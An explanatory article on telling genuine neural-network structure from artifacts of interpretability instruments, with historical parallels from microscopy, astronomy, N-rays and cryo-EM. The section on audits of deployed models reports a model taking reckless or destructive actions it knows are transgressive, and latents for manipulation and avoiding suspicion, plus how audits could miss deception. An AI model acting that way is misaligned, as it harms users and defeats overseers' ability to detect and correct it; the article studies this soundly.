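# Distinguishing genuine model structure from artifacts of interpretability instruments

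## What is an artifact of an interpretability tool?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Developers design the training process, but the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) don't come with an explanation of what they do. Researchers therefore build instruments, which are procedures that turn weights, or the numbers a network computes as it runs, into a description of what the network contains. One instrument might return a direction that tracks the sentiment of a sentence, and another might return a diagram of how the parts that complete a pattern are connected.

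Some of these descriptions are true of the network, but others are artifacts. An artifact is a reported structure that the instrument, its settings or the data would produce even if the network lacked it. Artifacts are hard to spot because they can be tidy and perfectly repeatable. Understanding how they arise requires knowing what the instruments measure.

### Activations, features and superposition

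A language model represents words as long lists of numbers called activations, which Anthropic's plain-language page *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares to neural activity in a brain. Most of today's language models are transformers, in which each layer reads from a running total, called the residual stream, and adds its output back to that total. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the activation at any layer as the initial encoding of the input plus everything the components up to that point have added. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, each activation has 2,304 numbers, so it is an arrow in a space of 2,304 dimensions.

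A neuron, a single entry in the list, could serve as a unit of meaning if it responded to only one thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points to vision networks in which some neurons do respond to one thing, such as a curve, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. There is no reason to expect them in the residual stream, because rotating the whole space and undoing the rotation in the weights that follow gives an identical model with different neurons.

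So researchers look for directions. On this view each feature, meaning a property of the input that the network itself represents, has its own direction, and an activation is a weighted sum of them:

$$x = \sum_j a_j f_j$$

Here $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is its strength, which is zero for most features at any given moment. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the word "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

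A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks use these extra directions to store more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues produced this effect in a small network that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were almost always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When features were absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so one feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 along its neighbour's direction. This interference does little harm when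 features are rare, because they seldom occur together.

Both ideas are still hypotheses. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some concepts in curved or many-dimensional shapes, and that neurons can respond to several unrelated things even when there are enough neurons for each thing to have its own. The field also doesn't agree on what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input as a feature but decided against it, because "cat" and "car" seem to be features while "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of two. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that changing a feature should change the behaviour connected with the concept.

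### Four kinds of instrument

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sorts the field's methods by whether a researcher starts with a concept and searches the network for it, or breaks the network into parts and then asks what each part does.

To build a probe, researchers choose a concept and collect inputs labeled for it, such as positive and negative film reviews. They record the model's activations at one layer and train a small classifier to predict the label from them. This produces an accuracy figure and, if the classifier is linear, a direction. High accuracy on new examples means that a classifier can predict the property from the activations, but it doesn't show that the network itself uses that information. Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes detect correlations, not causal variables.

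Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. An SAE is a second, smaller network that rebuilds activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time. Its entries are called latents, to keep them distinct from the features they may or may not match. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set it out in two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

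$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a list of latent values $z$. The function $\sigma$ (often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero) switches most of them off. Each column $d_j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the dictionary, and the decoder adds up the active ones to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. For Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 latents, 32 for every dimension. Training lowers this loss, averaged over a great many activations:

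$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\right]$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the right-hand term is the sum of the latent values, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. The sum replaces a more natural penalty, the number of active latents (L0), because L0 has a slope of zero almost everywhere and gradient descent needs a slope to follow, as Barez and colleagues explain. They also explain that trainers usually hold the dictionary directions at length one because an SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking its latent values and lengthening its directions, without becoming sparser. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest latents.

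Researchers hope that the learned directions $d_j$ will match the network's own directions $f_j$, but training rewards only accurate, sparse reconstruction. Because $f_j$ does not appear in the loss, a low loss does not guarantee a match.

Activation patching finds out what a part of the network does by tampering with it. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher runs the sentence again, but at one layer swaps in the activation from "The Colosseum is in", lets the rest of the computation proceed, and measures how far the preference for "Paris" falls. In symbols, the effect of a component $S$ on an input $x$ is

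$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M\big(f(x_{[S\leftarrow \tilde{h}]})\big)$$

where $f$ is the model, $M$ is a score such as the preference for the right answer, and $\tilde{h}$ is the replacement. Some researchers use zeros or an average activation as the replacement, and the choice can change the answer, which is one of several hazards of the method.

Circuit discovery applies the same operation across a whole network to find a circuit, the set of components and connections that carries out one behaviour. The ACDC algorithm works backwards from the output, patches one connection at a time, and deletes every connection whose effect falls below a threshold, leaving the circuit. In a well-known example from a two-layer model, the correct continuation of the sequence A B C A B is C. One attention head (a component that moves information between positions) copies information about each item to the next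 position, and a head in the later layer uses that information to find what followed B last time.

### Where a reported structure can come from

An artifact of an interpretability tool is a finding that the tool would report even if the network lacked the structure the finding describes. A tool can produce artifacts without being broken. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study in which a dead fish appeared to respond to photographs, uses a narrow form of this test, which is to run the whole analysis on a system known to contain no relevant mechanism and see whether it still produces an explanation. Researchers don't have a copy of the network they are studying that differs only in lacking the structure, so they need stand-ins, such as the same architecture with random weights.

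Structure in an interpretability tool's output can come from four sources, often several at once. One is the trained network, which is the source researchers hope for.

Artifacts can also come from the input data. In a small demonstration in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a copy of BERT (an early language model) with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Although the network had learned nothing, a simple probe on its activations predicted whether a review was positive with better than trivial accuracy. Part of this accuracy was due to chance in a small sample. The rest arose because random weights scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so a classifier can still find the sentiment. That sentiment comes from the reviews, so the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the network had learned about it.

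A tool's assumptions also affect its results. According to *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), the design of an SAE's encoder determines the shape of the regions where a latent can activate, so every SAE implicitly assumes something about how concepts are arranged in activation space. Its latents can specialise in single concepts only where that assumption fits. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) considers concepts that a network stores as a curve or a surface. A method that assumes directions represents such a shape by a group of directions whose combinations contain it, while a method that assumes points represents it by a set of points on it. The network is the same in both cases, so a list of directions is weak evidence that the network itself represents concepts as directions.

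Artifacts can also come from the analyst, who picks the layer, the examples, the threshold for deleting connections, and the handful of latents to show out of tens of thousands, and who writes the labels. Barez and colleagues note that a label such as "borzoi detector" may reflect a subjective human choice, and that the evidence can be consistent with more than one mechanism. They give the example of small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Chughtai and colleagues explained the learned algorithm in one way in 2023, Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that both were incomplete, even though both came from careful work on networks far simpler than a language model.

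### A worked example

Suppose a network has two-dimensional activations and two features, "cat" with direction (1, 0) and "car" with direction (0, 1). If an input contains "cat" at strength 2 and "car" at strength 1, its activation is (2, 1).

Now describe that activation with a dictionary that may use only one latent per input, and suppose it contains the direction (0.8, 0.6), which has length one. The best latent value is the projection of the activation onto that direction:

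$$2 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.6 = 2.2$$

The reconstruction is 2.2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.76, 1.32). Its squared length is 4.84, against 5 for the original, so one latent captures 96.8% of it. The true "cat" direction would reconstruct (2, 0) and capture 80%, and the true "car" direction would capture 20%.

The network does not use the direction (0.8, 0.6), yet this direction captures more of the activation than either of the directions the network does use. A dictionary has to serve many inputs, and the mixed direction keeps its advantage as long as cats and cars appear together. For an activation of (2, 2), it captures 98%, while either true feature captures 50%. An input with only a cat, such as (3, 0), would reveal the mixture, because the mixed direction captures only 64% of that activation. Two of the four sources combine to produce this artifact: a tool limited to one latent and data in which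 the features coincide. An analyst who looked at the inputs that activate the latent most strongly would see cats and cars, label it "cats and cars", and find that the label predicts the latent fairly well.

With a second active latent, exact reconstruction still does not identify the true pair. The true pair rebuilds (2, 1) exactly with latent values 2 and 1, but the pair (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) also does so, with latent values 2/3 and 5/3. Those values add up to about 2.33 instead of 3, so for this activation the sparsity penalty in the SAE loss favours the pair that contains the mixture. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the problem of incompatible explanations fitting the same observations equally well as the deepest of the field's statistical problems, because more data of the same kind will not resolve it.

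Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same thing at a larger scale. They generated artificial activations from 50 known features in 100 dimensions, with 11 features active on average, and trained an SAE that could use only 5 latents per input. Its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features under the same limit. In a smaller version with five features, two of them active on average, they started the SAE at the correct dictionary and allowed it 1.8 active latents instead of 2. Training turned its latents into mixtures of features. They also proved that with too few active latents, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error. Too many active latents also produced mixtures, though many latents stayed correct.

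They conclude that most commonly used SAEs allow too few active latents. This conclusion is less certain than the toy results, because nobody knows the right number for a real language model and they had to infer it from how much the dictionary's directions overlap.

### Audits of deployed models

Developers now use these instruments to judge models that the public will use. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's methods, describes an SAE trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview, with latents labelled "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". In the 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. It added that its interpretability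 analyses indicate that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". This claim about the model's internals can't be more reliable than the instruments used to support it.

An artifact can make a model look more or less dangerous to an auditor than it is. If a latent labelled "avoiding suspicion" were really a mixture of secrecy and ordinary tact, its activation could look like evidence of intent where there was none. Barez and colleagues worry more about the opposite error. They imagine a safety team that examines the 1,000 latents most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception, and declares the model safer, while latents with harmless labels cause the deception. An SAE is a stand-in for the model, so it may contain features the model lacks and miss ones it has. Barez and colleagues advise auditors to limit their claims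 to what they searched. For example, an auditor can write that no deception circuit was found among the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores, but should not write that no deception circuit exists.

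## How did microscopes and telescopes show things that were not there?

Biologists, astronomers and physicists had to separate artifacts from real structures long before neural networks existed, and some of their cases are documented well enough to show which test settled the question. Competent observers reported mesosomes in bacteria, canals on Mars and a form of radiation called N-rays, none of which exist. Conversely, many biologists suspected for decades that the Golgi apparatus, a real part of the cell, was an artifact of staining.

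### The bacterial mesosome

In the 1950s, nobody could look inside a living bacterium with an electron microscope, because the specimen had to be dry, very thin and loaded with heavy elements that scatter electrons. Microscopists killed the cells with a chemical fixative, removed their water, embedded them in a solid block and cut slices from it. For bacteria, many of them used a recipe from Geneva, which more than 890 publications had cited by 1983. Ryter (1983), who worked on the recipe between 1953 and 1958, recalled that the fixation then used for animal cells gave poor results in bacteria. The Geneva group got its best images of the region that holds the DNA by using 1% osmium tetroxide in a buffer at pH 6.0, with calcium and amino acids, followed by uranyl acetate. The group chose the recipe for its effect on DNA, so it might not have preserved membranes equally well.

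The slices contained a structure that biologists had not seen with light microscopes. *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'* (Nanninga, 2023), a memoir of work at the University of Amsterdam, traces it to 1953, when Chapman and Hillier described "peripheral bodies". In 1960 Fitz-James reported a membranous body in the middle of *Bacillus megaterium* and called it a mesosome. A year later Woutera van Iterson, who led the Amsterdam laboratory, called such bodies chondrioids, supposing they were the bacterial version of mitochondria, which supply energy in animal and plant cells.

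By 1974 the proposed functions of mesosomes had grown to include DNA replication and separation, secretion, photosynthesis, nitrogen fixation, nitrification and spore formation. Higgins and Daneo-Moore, who listed these functions that year in *Factors Influencing the Frequency of Mesosomes Observed in Fixed and Unfixed Cells*, noted that microbiologists had assigned most of them from the position and number of mesosomes in cells doing a particular job. Biochemical evidence came slowly because nobody had found a marker, an enzyme or other chemical that occurred only in mesosomes, and without one they were hard to purify.

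Microbiologists still had good reasons to believe in mesosomes. They were common and turned up in the same places. In growing *Streptococcus faecalis*, about three-quarters of the slices through the middle of a cell contained one, usually attached to the wall forming between the two daughter cells. Mesosomes also fitted a theory proposed by Jacob, Brenner and Cuzin in 1963, that a bacterium's DNA is attached to its membrane, so that growth of the cell's envelope pulls the two copies apart. Mesosomes seemed to touch both the membrane and the DNA, and Ryter used successive slices of *Bacillus subtilis* to build a model in which a mesosome holds the DNA and then splits in two. For 15 years, microscopists also read images from a variety of preparations as support for the mesosome, according to the historian Nicolas Rasmussen, whose account Sylvia Culp relates in *Defending Robustness* (1994).

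Doubts about mesosomes began with freeze-fracture, which can prepare cells without a fixative. A microscopist freezes living cells, cracks them open in a vacuum, coats the broken surface with metal and examines the metal replica. The inventors of the method had found that frozen yeast could go on growing after thawing, so the replicas came from cells that had been alive when they froze. Nanninga began applying it to *B. subtilis* around 1967. He later recalled that cells frozen directly showed no mesosomes, though Higgins and Daneo-Moore, summarising his results at the time, wrote "only a few". Cells treated the same way, except that he fixed them with osmium tetroxide before freezing, showed plenty, which proved that freeze-fracture could reveal a mesosome if there was one.

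Conference audiences responded with "disbelief and sometimes outspoken hostility". Nanninga ended a 1971 paper by advising only that "some care is needed" in interpreting fixed material, and he admits that this softened his real opinion. In *The Bacterial Nucleoid* (2023), another memoir from the same laboratory, Woldringh remembers "emotional and unsolvable discussions about mesosomes".

Higgins and Daneo-Moore set out to test Nanninga's doubt in *S. faecalis*. They examined at least 50 freeze-fractured cells for each treatment, usually from two experiments:

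| Treatment before freezing | Cells with visible mesosomes |
|---|---|
| None, frozen directly | 2% |
| Chilled over ice | 6% |
| 20% glycerol at 37 °C | 27% |
| Chilled over ice, then 20% glycerol | 50% |
| Osmium tetroxide | 65% |
| Glutaraldehyde, another fixative | 72% |

The osmium figure comes from the cleanest fractures. Most osmium-fixed samples broke badly, and only 8–14% of the cells in them showed mesosomes.

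Higgins and Daneo-Moore concluded that mesosomes were real, although these numbers seem to confirm Nanninga's result. Nanninga had suggested that a fixative might make mesosomes grow by disturbing the cell's chemistry. Higgins and Daneo-Moore found that both fixatives halted the production of DNA, RNA and protein, which left no obvious way for new structure to grow. They proposed that a mesosome in an unfixed cell tends to crack straight across, which makes it hard to see, and that fixatives and glycerol make it crack along its surface. But a fixative could produce a mesosome without any synthesis, by folding membrane that is already there, and cold glycerol might do the same.

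They also argued that mesosomes must be real because their size depended on the cell's physiology. When they blocked protein synthesis with an antibiotic before fixing the cells, the average area of mesosome membrane in a slice nearly doubled. But an artifact made from real membrane will also change when the membrane does. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont*, a 2022 study of a compound made by bacteria that live inside a citrus pest, gives a modern example. *B. subtilis* grown with the compound for 12 hours often contained mesosome-like structures, which were not conspicuous in untreated cells. The paper accepts that fixatives cause mesosomes, and takes their abundance as a sign that the compound had altered the membrane. The artifact can therefore reveal a change in the cell even though the living cell contains no such organelle.

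Over the next decade, evidence against the mesosome grew. Silva and colleagues showed in 1976 how much its structure varied with chemical fixation, and in 1981 Ebersold, Cordier and Lüthy called mesosomes "method dependent artifacts" in the title of a paper. Then Dubochet, McDowell and colleagues (1983), in *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria*, examined slices of bacteria in glassy ice, without fixation, staining or drying. The knife damaged the slices severely, but always along the direction of the cut, so they could recognise the damage and allow for it. They confirmed that mesosomes are artifacts that "appear in large numbers during osmium fixation". Their images resolved the cell envelope to about 3 nanometres and showed a membrane 5.5 nanometres thick in *Staphylococcus aureus*, so a bag of folded membranes should have been easy to see.

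The absence of mesosomes from the more gently prepared frozen slices was stronger evidence that they were artifacts because nothing outside microscopy supported their existence. In the same slices, the DNA of growing bacteria appeared only as an ill-defined central region, and it became clearer after fixing or staining. Nobody concluded that the DNA was an artifact, because genetic experiments and radioactive labelling had already established that it existed and formed a circle.

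Thirty years passed between the first sighting of mesosomes and the frozen-hydrated slices. Philosophers still dispute which kind of reasoning settled the case, and Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, rejects Culp's account. But the crucial observations came from samples prepared without the fixative.

### The canals of Mars

Giovanni Schiaparelli, director of the Brera Observatory in Milan, mapped a network of lines on Mars in 1877 and called them *canali*, Italian for channels. The word was mistranslated as "canals", and the error persisted. *The Times* of London ran the headline "Canals on the Planet Mars" on 13 April 1882 (North Coast Journal, *canals on mars*). Schiaparelli's maps and Camille Flammarion's popular writings influenced Percival Lowell, who began observing from Arizona in 1894 (RH, 2009, *Observations of Mars in 1894*). Lowell took the regularity of the lines as a sign of intelligent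 builders.

For 25 years, many astronomers drew canals on Mars in similar positions, and the canals acquired names and standard charts. Other experienced observers didn't see them. Nathaniel Green, a professional artist with a powerful telescope, thought they were the edges of differently shaded regions. Walter Maunder of the Royal Observatory at Greenwich suggested in 1894 that the eye was combining details too small to see separately into lines.

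Maunder later tested this idea on people who knew nothing about Mars. *Experiments as to the Actuality of the “Canals” observed on Mars* (Evans and Maunder, 1903) describes 13 experiments with boys from the Royal Hospital School in Greenwich, most of them aged 12 to 14. A class of about 20 boys sat at measured distances from a disc between 3 and 6 inches across. Each boy was given a sheet of paper with an empty circle and told to draw everything he was sure he could see, and nobody mentioned lines.

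The disc in the opening experiment carried the planet's large dark markings and six black dots, but no lines. Five of the six boys who sat about 35 feet away drew fine straight lines between dots, matching the positions of named canals. None of the 14 boys who sat nearer or farther away did.

The most informative disc had no canals either, only small irregular marks and some winding, river-like ones. Thirty-nine boys copied it, and 16 of them copied it again from a closer seat:

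| Approximate distance in feet | Drawings | Canals per drawing |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 17 | 8 | 3.25 |
| 19 | 5 | 3.20 |
| 23 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 25 | 3 | 5.00 |
| 28 | 8 | 2.63 |
| 33 | 9 | 1.67 |
| 37 | 11 | 1.27 |

The groups are small, especially at the peak, but the rise and fall makes sense because boys in the nearest seats could begin to see the marks as they were, while many at the back didn't see them at all. Canals were most common a little beyond the distance at which the marks were distinct.

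Three of the boys also drew the same short canal, which was on neither the disc nor Schiaparelli's maps. Across the experiments, the boys agreed more about the canals than about the broad features of the original. Those who drew most accurately generally drew the most canals, and practice increased the number. An astronomer would normally take agreement, skill and experience as reasons to trust an observation, but here all three accompanied the artifact.

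Two of the other discs served as controls. One had the outlines of the dark regions but no small marks inside the bright ones, and none of the 19 boys who copied it drew a canal. This counted against a rival suggestion that the outlines alone were enough to produce the impression of canals. The other had real lines, and ten out of eleven boys drew them without hesitation. Evans and Maunder considered this result especially important because the eye can detect a line much narrower than the smallest visible dot. If Mars really had the lines on the charts, they argued, every observer would see them and there would be no controversy.

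The experiments showed that people can see unresolved detail as canals, but they could not show that Mars had the right kind of detail. The resemblance to the charts was also partly due to the design, since one of the river-like marks ran into a small bay at the mouth of a charted canal. Evans and Maunder nevertheless said the canals did not exist, while insisting that astronomers had truthfully drawn what they saw.

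It took close-up images to settle whether Mars had canals. The Mariner 4 spacecraft sent them back in 1965, and according to Passerino Editore's *the canals of mars*, a publisher's summary, they disproved the canals entirely.

### N-rays

Evans and Maunder noted that something on the disc had prompted every canal the boys drew. The physicist René Blondlot and his colleagues in Nancy reported effects that may have had no such prompt. In 1903 Blondlot said he had discovered a new radiation that slightly brightened a spark or a patch of phosphorescent paint. The observer judged the change by eye in a dark room.

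Other laboratories soon supported Blondlot. Tes' *historic blunders 15* says that dozens of scientists replicated his experiments, including Jean Becquerel. According to The Skeptic's *The Blondlot Bombshell*, French teams reported that N-rays passed through wood, paper and aluminium but not water, and that living and dead bodies emitted them. Blondlot also had photographs, which seemed to remove the need to rely on an observer's eyesight (MIT Libraries, 2011). But many leading physicists outside France could not detect the rays.

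One of them, the American physicist Robert W. Wood, visited the laboratory in 1904 and described the visit in a letter to *Nature* dated 22 September, which Kook Science's *N ray* reproduces. Wood could not see the spark brighten, and his hosts told him his eyes were not sensitive enough. He proposed a test that did not depend on his eyes: he would put his hand in the path of the rays at moments of his choosing, and the observer would say when the screen changed. The observer got no answer right. He reported changes while Wood's hand was still, and the changes he reported when the hand moved bore no relation to its movements.

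Wood then watched an experiment in which an aluminium prism was supposed to bend the rays into a spectrum. The observer located bright and dark bands by moving a thin line of phosphorescent paint across it. He claimed to detect shifts of less than 0.1 millimetres, although the slit that admitted the rays was about 3 millimetres wide. In the dark, Wood removed the prism. The bands should have vanished or moved, but the observer kept finding them in the same places. Later accounts add details, such as MIT Libraries' report that Wood hid the prism in his pocket, but in his letter Wood remarked only briefly that removing it made no apparent difference.

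He also asked the observer and an assistant to tell from the screen which way round he had placed the prism. They were wrong in all three trials and blamed fatigue. Three wrong answers are weak evidence on their own, because a person guessing between left and right has a one in eight chance of missing three times in a row. The missing prism is much stronger evidence, because the bands could not depend on a prism that was not there. In another demonstration, a steel file held near the eyes was supposed to make a dim clock face clearer. A piece of wood of the same size and shape worked just as well when the observer did not know about the exchange.

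Photographing the spark did not make the evidence independent of the experimenter's expectations. Wood estimated that the spark's brightness varied by about 25% from moment to moment. The experimenter built up each pair of images from five-second exposures, shifting the plate by hand between them, and he knew which image was supposed to be brighter. He could have produced the difference by unconsciously exposing that image for a fraction of a second longer each time.

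Wood admitted that he arrived doubtful, and he proposed an experiment that would not depend on his word. One person would place one of two identical-looking screens in front of the apparatus. One screen contained wet paper, which should block the rays, and the other contained dry paper, which should let them through. Another person would take a dozen or more photographs without knowing which screen was in use. If N-rays existed, the photographs taken with the wet screen would differ consistently from those taken with the dry one.

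### The Golgi apparatus

Scientists can also mistakenly doubt a structure that is real. In 1873 Camillo Golgi invented a silver stain that made single nerve cells stand out in black. In April 1898 he told the Medical-Surgical Society of Pavia about a "fine and elegant network" inside them, separate from the nucleus and the outer membrane. *The Golgi Apparatus*, a historical and medical review, recounts that Golgi had noticed the structure earlier but could not stain it consistently. His colleague Emilio Veratti found it in another type of nerve cell, and Golgi eventually stained it reproducibly in certain brain cells of the barn owl.

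Many biologists had reasonable grounds for not believing that the Golgi apparatus was real. It appeared in some preparations and not in others, and the methods for showing it deposited silver or osmium in the cell, both known sources of artifacts. *Golgi apparatus analyzed by cryo-electron microscopy* describes a field split into "believers" and "non-believers" because nobody could observe the structure directly. The dispute lasted about half a century.

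Electron microscopes existed from the 1930s but could not help at first. *From EM to AI*, a history of the technique, explains that early microscopists could not reliably cut specimens thin enough to see much inside a cell. Once they could cut slices under about 100 nanometres thick, they found the Golgi complex. *Morpho-Functional Architecture of the Golgi Complex of Neuroendocrine Cells* credits Dalton and Felix's images from the 1950s with settling the matter. The images showed flattened sacs surrounded by tubules and small bubbles of membrane.

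This was better evidence than the silver stain, but it was not wholly independent of the old methods. Electron microscopists also used osmium and other heavy metals and removed the cell's water, much as they did when they found mesosomes. Anyone who accepted every membranous body in an electron micrograph in 1960 would have been right about the Golgi apparatus but wrong about the mesosome. Researchers could distinguish the two cases once they used methods that did not rely on the same preparation. *What is the Golgi apparatus, and why are we asking?* (Munro, 2011) describes how they labelled newly made proteins with radioactivity and followed them through the stacked sacs on their way to the cell's surface. The organelle also modifies the sugars attached to those proteins. No proposed function for the mesosome survived this sort of test.

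How consistently a structure appeared would have been a poor guide to whether it was real. The mesosome appeared reliably in fixed cells but was an artifact, and the Golgi apparatus was real even though it stained erratically. A biologist in 1900 could reasonably say that the silver stain had not established that the Golgi network existed, but had no good reason to say that it did not.

### The checks and their equivalents

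One check, drawn from the mesosome case, is to prepare the sample differently, leaving out the suspect step but using a method that could still show the structure. For a neural network, this means examining the same activations with a method that does not share the first method's assumptions. Another check, drawn from the schoolboys' disc, is to examine a target known to lack the structure. For a neural network, that target is a network with random weights, which must resemble the trained one in other relevant ways, as the disc had to resemble a distant planet.

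Wood's removal of the prism was a blind intervention. A researcher can do the same by changing a network, or the examples used to label a latent, without telling the person who interprets the result. Whoever makes the change has to keep a record of it and decide in advance what a real effect would look like.

Settling whether the Golgi apparatus was real required a better instrument. Blinding observers could have shown whether they agreed about the black threads in silver-stained cells, but not whether the threads were there before the cells were stained.

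## How can data analysis produce structure from noise?

The mesosome formed while a microscopist was preparing the cell, so the microscope accurately recorded something that was on the slide. Artifacts can also form after the measurement, when a researcher aligns, averages, filters or summarises the results. Most interpretability artifacts arise at this stage, because a computer can read a network's activations exactly and without disturbing them. Structural biologists, brain-imaging researchers and geneticists have all encountered artifacts of analysis, and in several cases their origin can be explained mathematically.

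### Einstein from noise

Microscopists use cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) to work out the shape of a protein from pictures of many copies frozen in ice. A strong electron beam would damage the protein, so they use a weak one, and each picture is mostly noise. They line up thousands of pictures and average them, so the noise cancels and the protein remains. To line the pictures up, they often use a template, an image of what they expect to see.

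Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2024), in *Einstein from Noise*, analysed what happens when the pictures contain no protein at all. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a template, such as a photograph of Einstein, and generate many images of pure noise.
2. For each noise image, try every possible shift of the template and find the one that matches the noise best.
3. Shift the noise image back by that amount, so that its best match lines up with the template.
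4. Average all the shifted images.

In symbols,

$$\hat{R}_i = \arg\max_{\ell}\ \langle n_i,\, T_\ell x\rangle, \qquad \hat{x} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} T_{-\hat{R}_i}\, n_i$$

where $x$ is the template, $n_i$ is one of $M$ noise images, $T_\ell$ shifts an image by $\ell$ pixels, and $\hat{x}$ is the result. Without the alignment, the average would fade to a uniform grey. With it, Einstein appears. A figure in *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM*, an interview with Helen Saibil, shows the face emerging from 1,000 images of noise.

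A two-pixel image shows why this happens. Suppose the template is bright on the left and dark on the right, and each noise image consists of two random brightness values. The only possible shift swaps the two pixels, so alignment swaps them whenever the right one is brighter. Afterwards, the left pixel of every image is the larger of two random numbers. If the noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the left pixel averages about 0.56 and the right one about −0.56. The average has the template's pattern even though neither pixel was brighter on average before alignment.

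For larger images, the explanation relies on the fact that any image is a sum of waves. The phases of those waves (the positions of their crests) largely determine where edges and contours fall. Balanov and colleagues proved that, for normally distributed noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, the phases of the average converge to those of the template. The squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*M*, so collecting more data makes the artifact clearer. The strengths of the waves need not match the template's, so the result resembles the photograph without copying it.

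A weak real signal does not necessarily prevent an analysis from producing false structure. Yin and Ling (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems*, studied a model in which an analyst rotates noisy clouds of points to fit a template and then averages them. They found that, for most templates, adding a real signal of strength $\eta$ changed the average by an amount of order $\eta^2$. When $\eta$ is small, $\eta^2$ is far smaller, so the template still dominates the average.

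Templates can also introduce bias before any alignment, when a program searches a large image for patches that seem to contain a protein. Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory (2025), in *Structure from Noise*, showed that if the program keeps only the patches of noise that resemble a template, their average converges to the template, apart from its scale. They also tested simulated images that did contain a protein, the enzyme beta-galactosidase, with a signal about 1/25 as strong as the noise. Picking patches with templates of a ribosome, an unrelated structure, produced a three-dimensional map that mixed the two. The map's correlation with the true structure was 0.59, compared with 0.69 when the templates were correct. A ribosome is easy to notice where it doesn't belong, and they warn that a template only slightly different from the real protein could be more dangerous.

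Interpretability researchers select data in a similar way when they label a latent from the few inputs that activate it most. Those inputs will have something in common simply because the researchers chose them for strongly activating the same latent.

### The HIV dispute and half-data refinement

In May 2013, Youdong Mao and colleagues published a cryo-EM structure of the HIV envelope trimer, the three-part spike that the virus uses to attach to human cells. Four follow-up papers in the same journal debated whether the images contained any protein or only noise. In one, Richard Henderson explained how selecting image patches that match a template can turn noise into a convincing map. In another, Marin van Heel demonstrated this with random images.

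Three papers that October reported similar structures with three helices and no central cavity. Grant's *HIV Structural Studies Undermine Prior Work* reported that some scientists wanted the earlier paper retracted. Two of the three papers came from one collaboration, so they were not three independent confirmations. But the evidence included X-ray crystallography, which measures how a crystal scatters X-rays and does not require aligning noisy pictures of single molecules. *Stabilizing HIV-1 envelope glycoprotein trimers to induce neutralizing antibodies* describes an X-ray structure at a resolution of 4.7 ångströms (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre) and a cryo-EM structure of the same trimer at 5.8. Each structure included an attached antibody, and the antibody binding sites were clearly present. These results are strong evidence against the cavity, though they do not prove that Mao's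 pictures were pure noise.

The dispute drew attention to a safeguard that many laboratories were not using. *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution in 3D structure* (Chen, McMullan and colleagues, 2013) explains how noise becomes locked into a map. A program compares each picture with the current map to estimate the picture's position and orientation, builds a new map from the results, and repeats the process. If the map contains a chance feature, the program tends to turn the pictures so that their noise matches it, which strengthens the feature in the next map.

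Researchers commonly checked the result by dividing the pictures into two halves at the end, building a map from each, and scoring how well the maps agreed at each level of detail, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). But the program had already aligned all the pictures to the same map, so the two new maps could match because of shared noise. Researchers can avoid this by separating the halves at the start, refining each against its own map, and comparing the maps only at the end. Noise that builds up in one map would then match noise in the other only by chance.

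According to Chen and colleagues, researchers had known of this remedy for at least 12 years. Many resisted it because they expected a map made from half the pictures to be less accurate, and because overfitting made their results look better. Scheres and Chen had since found that keeping the halves separate did not lower the resolution.

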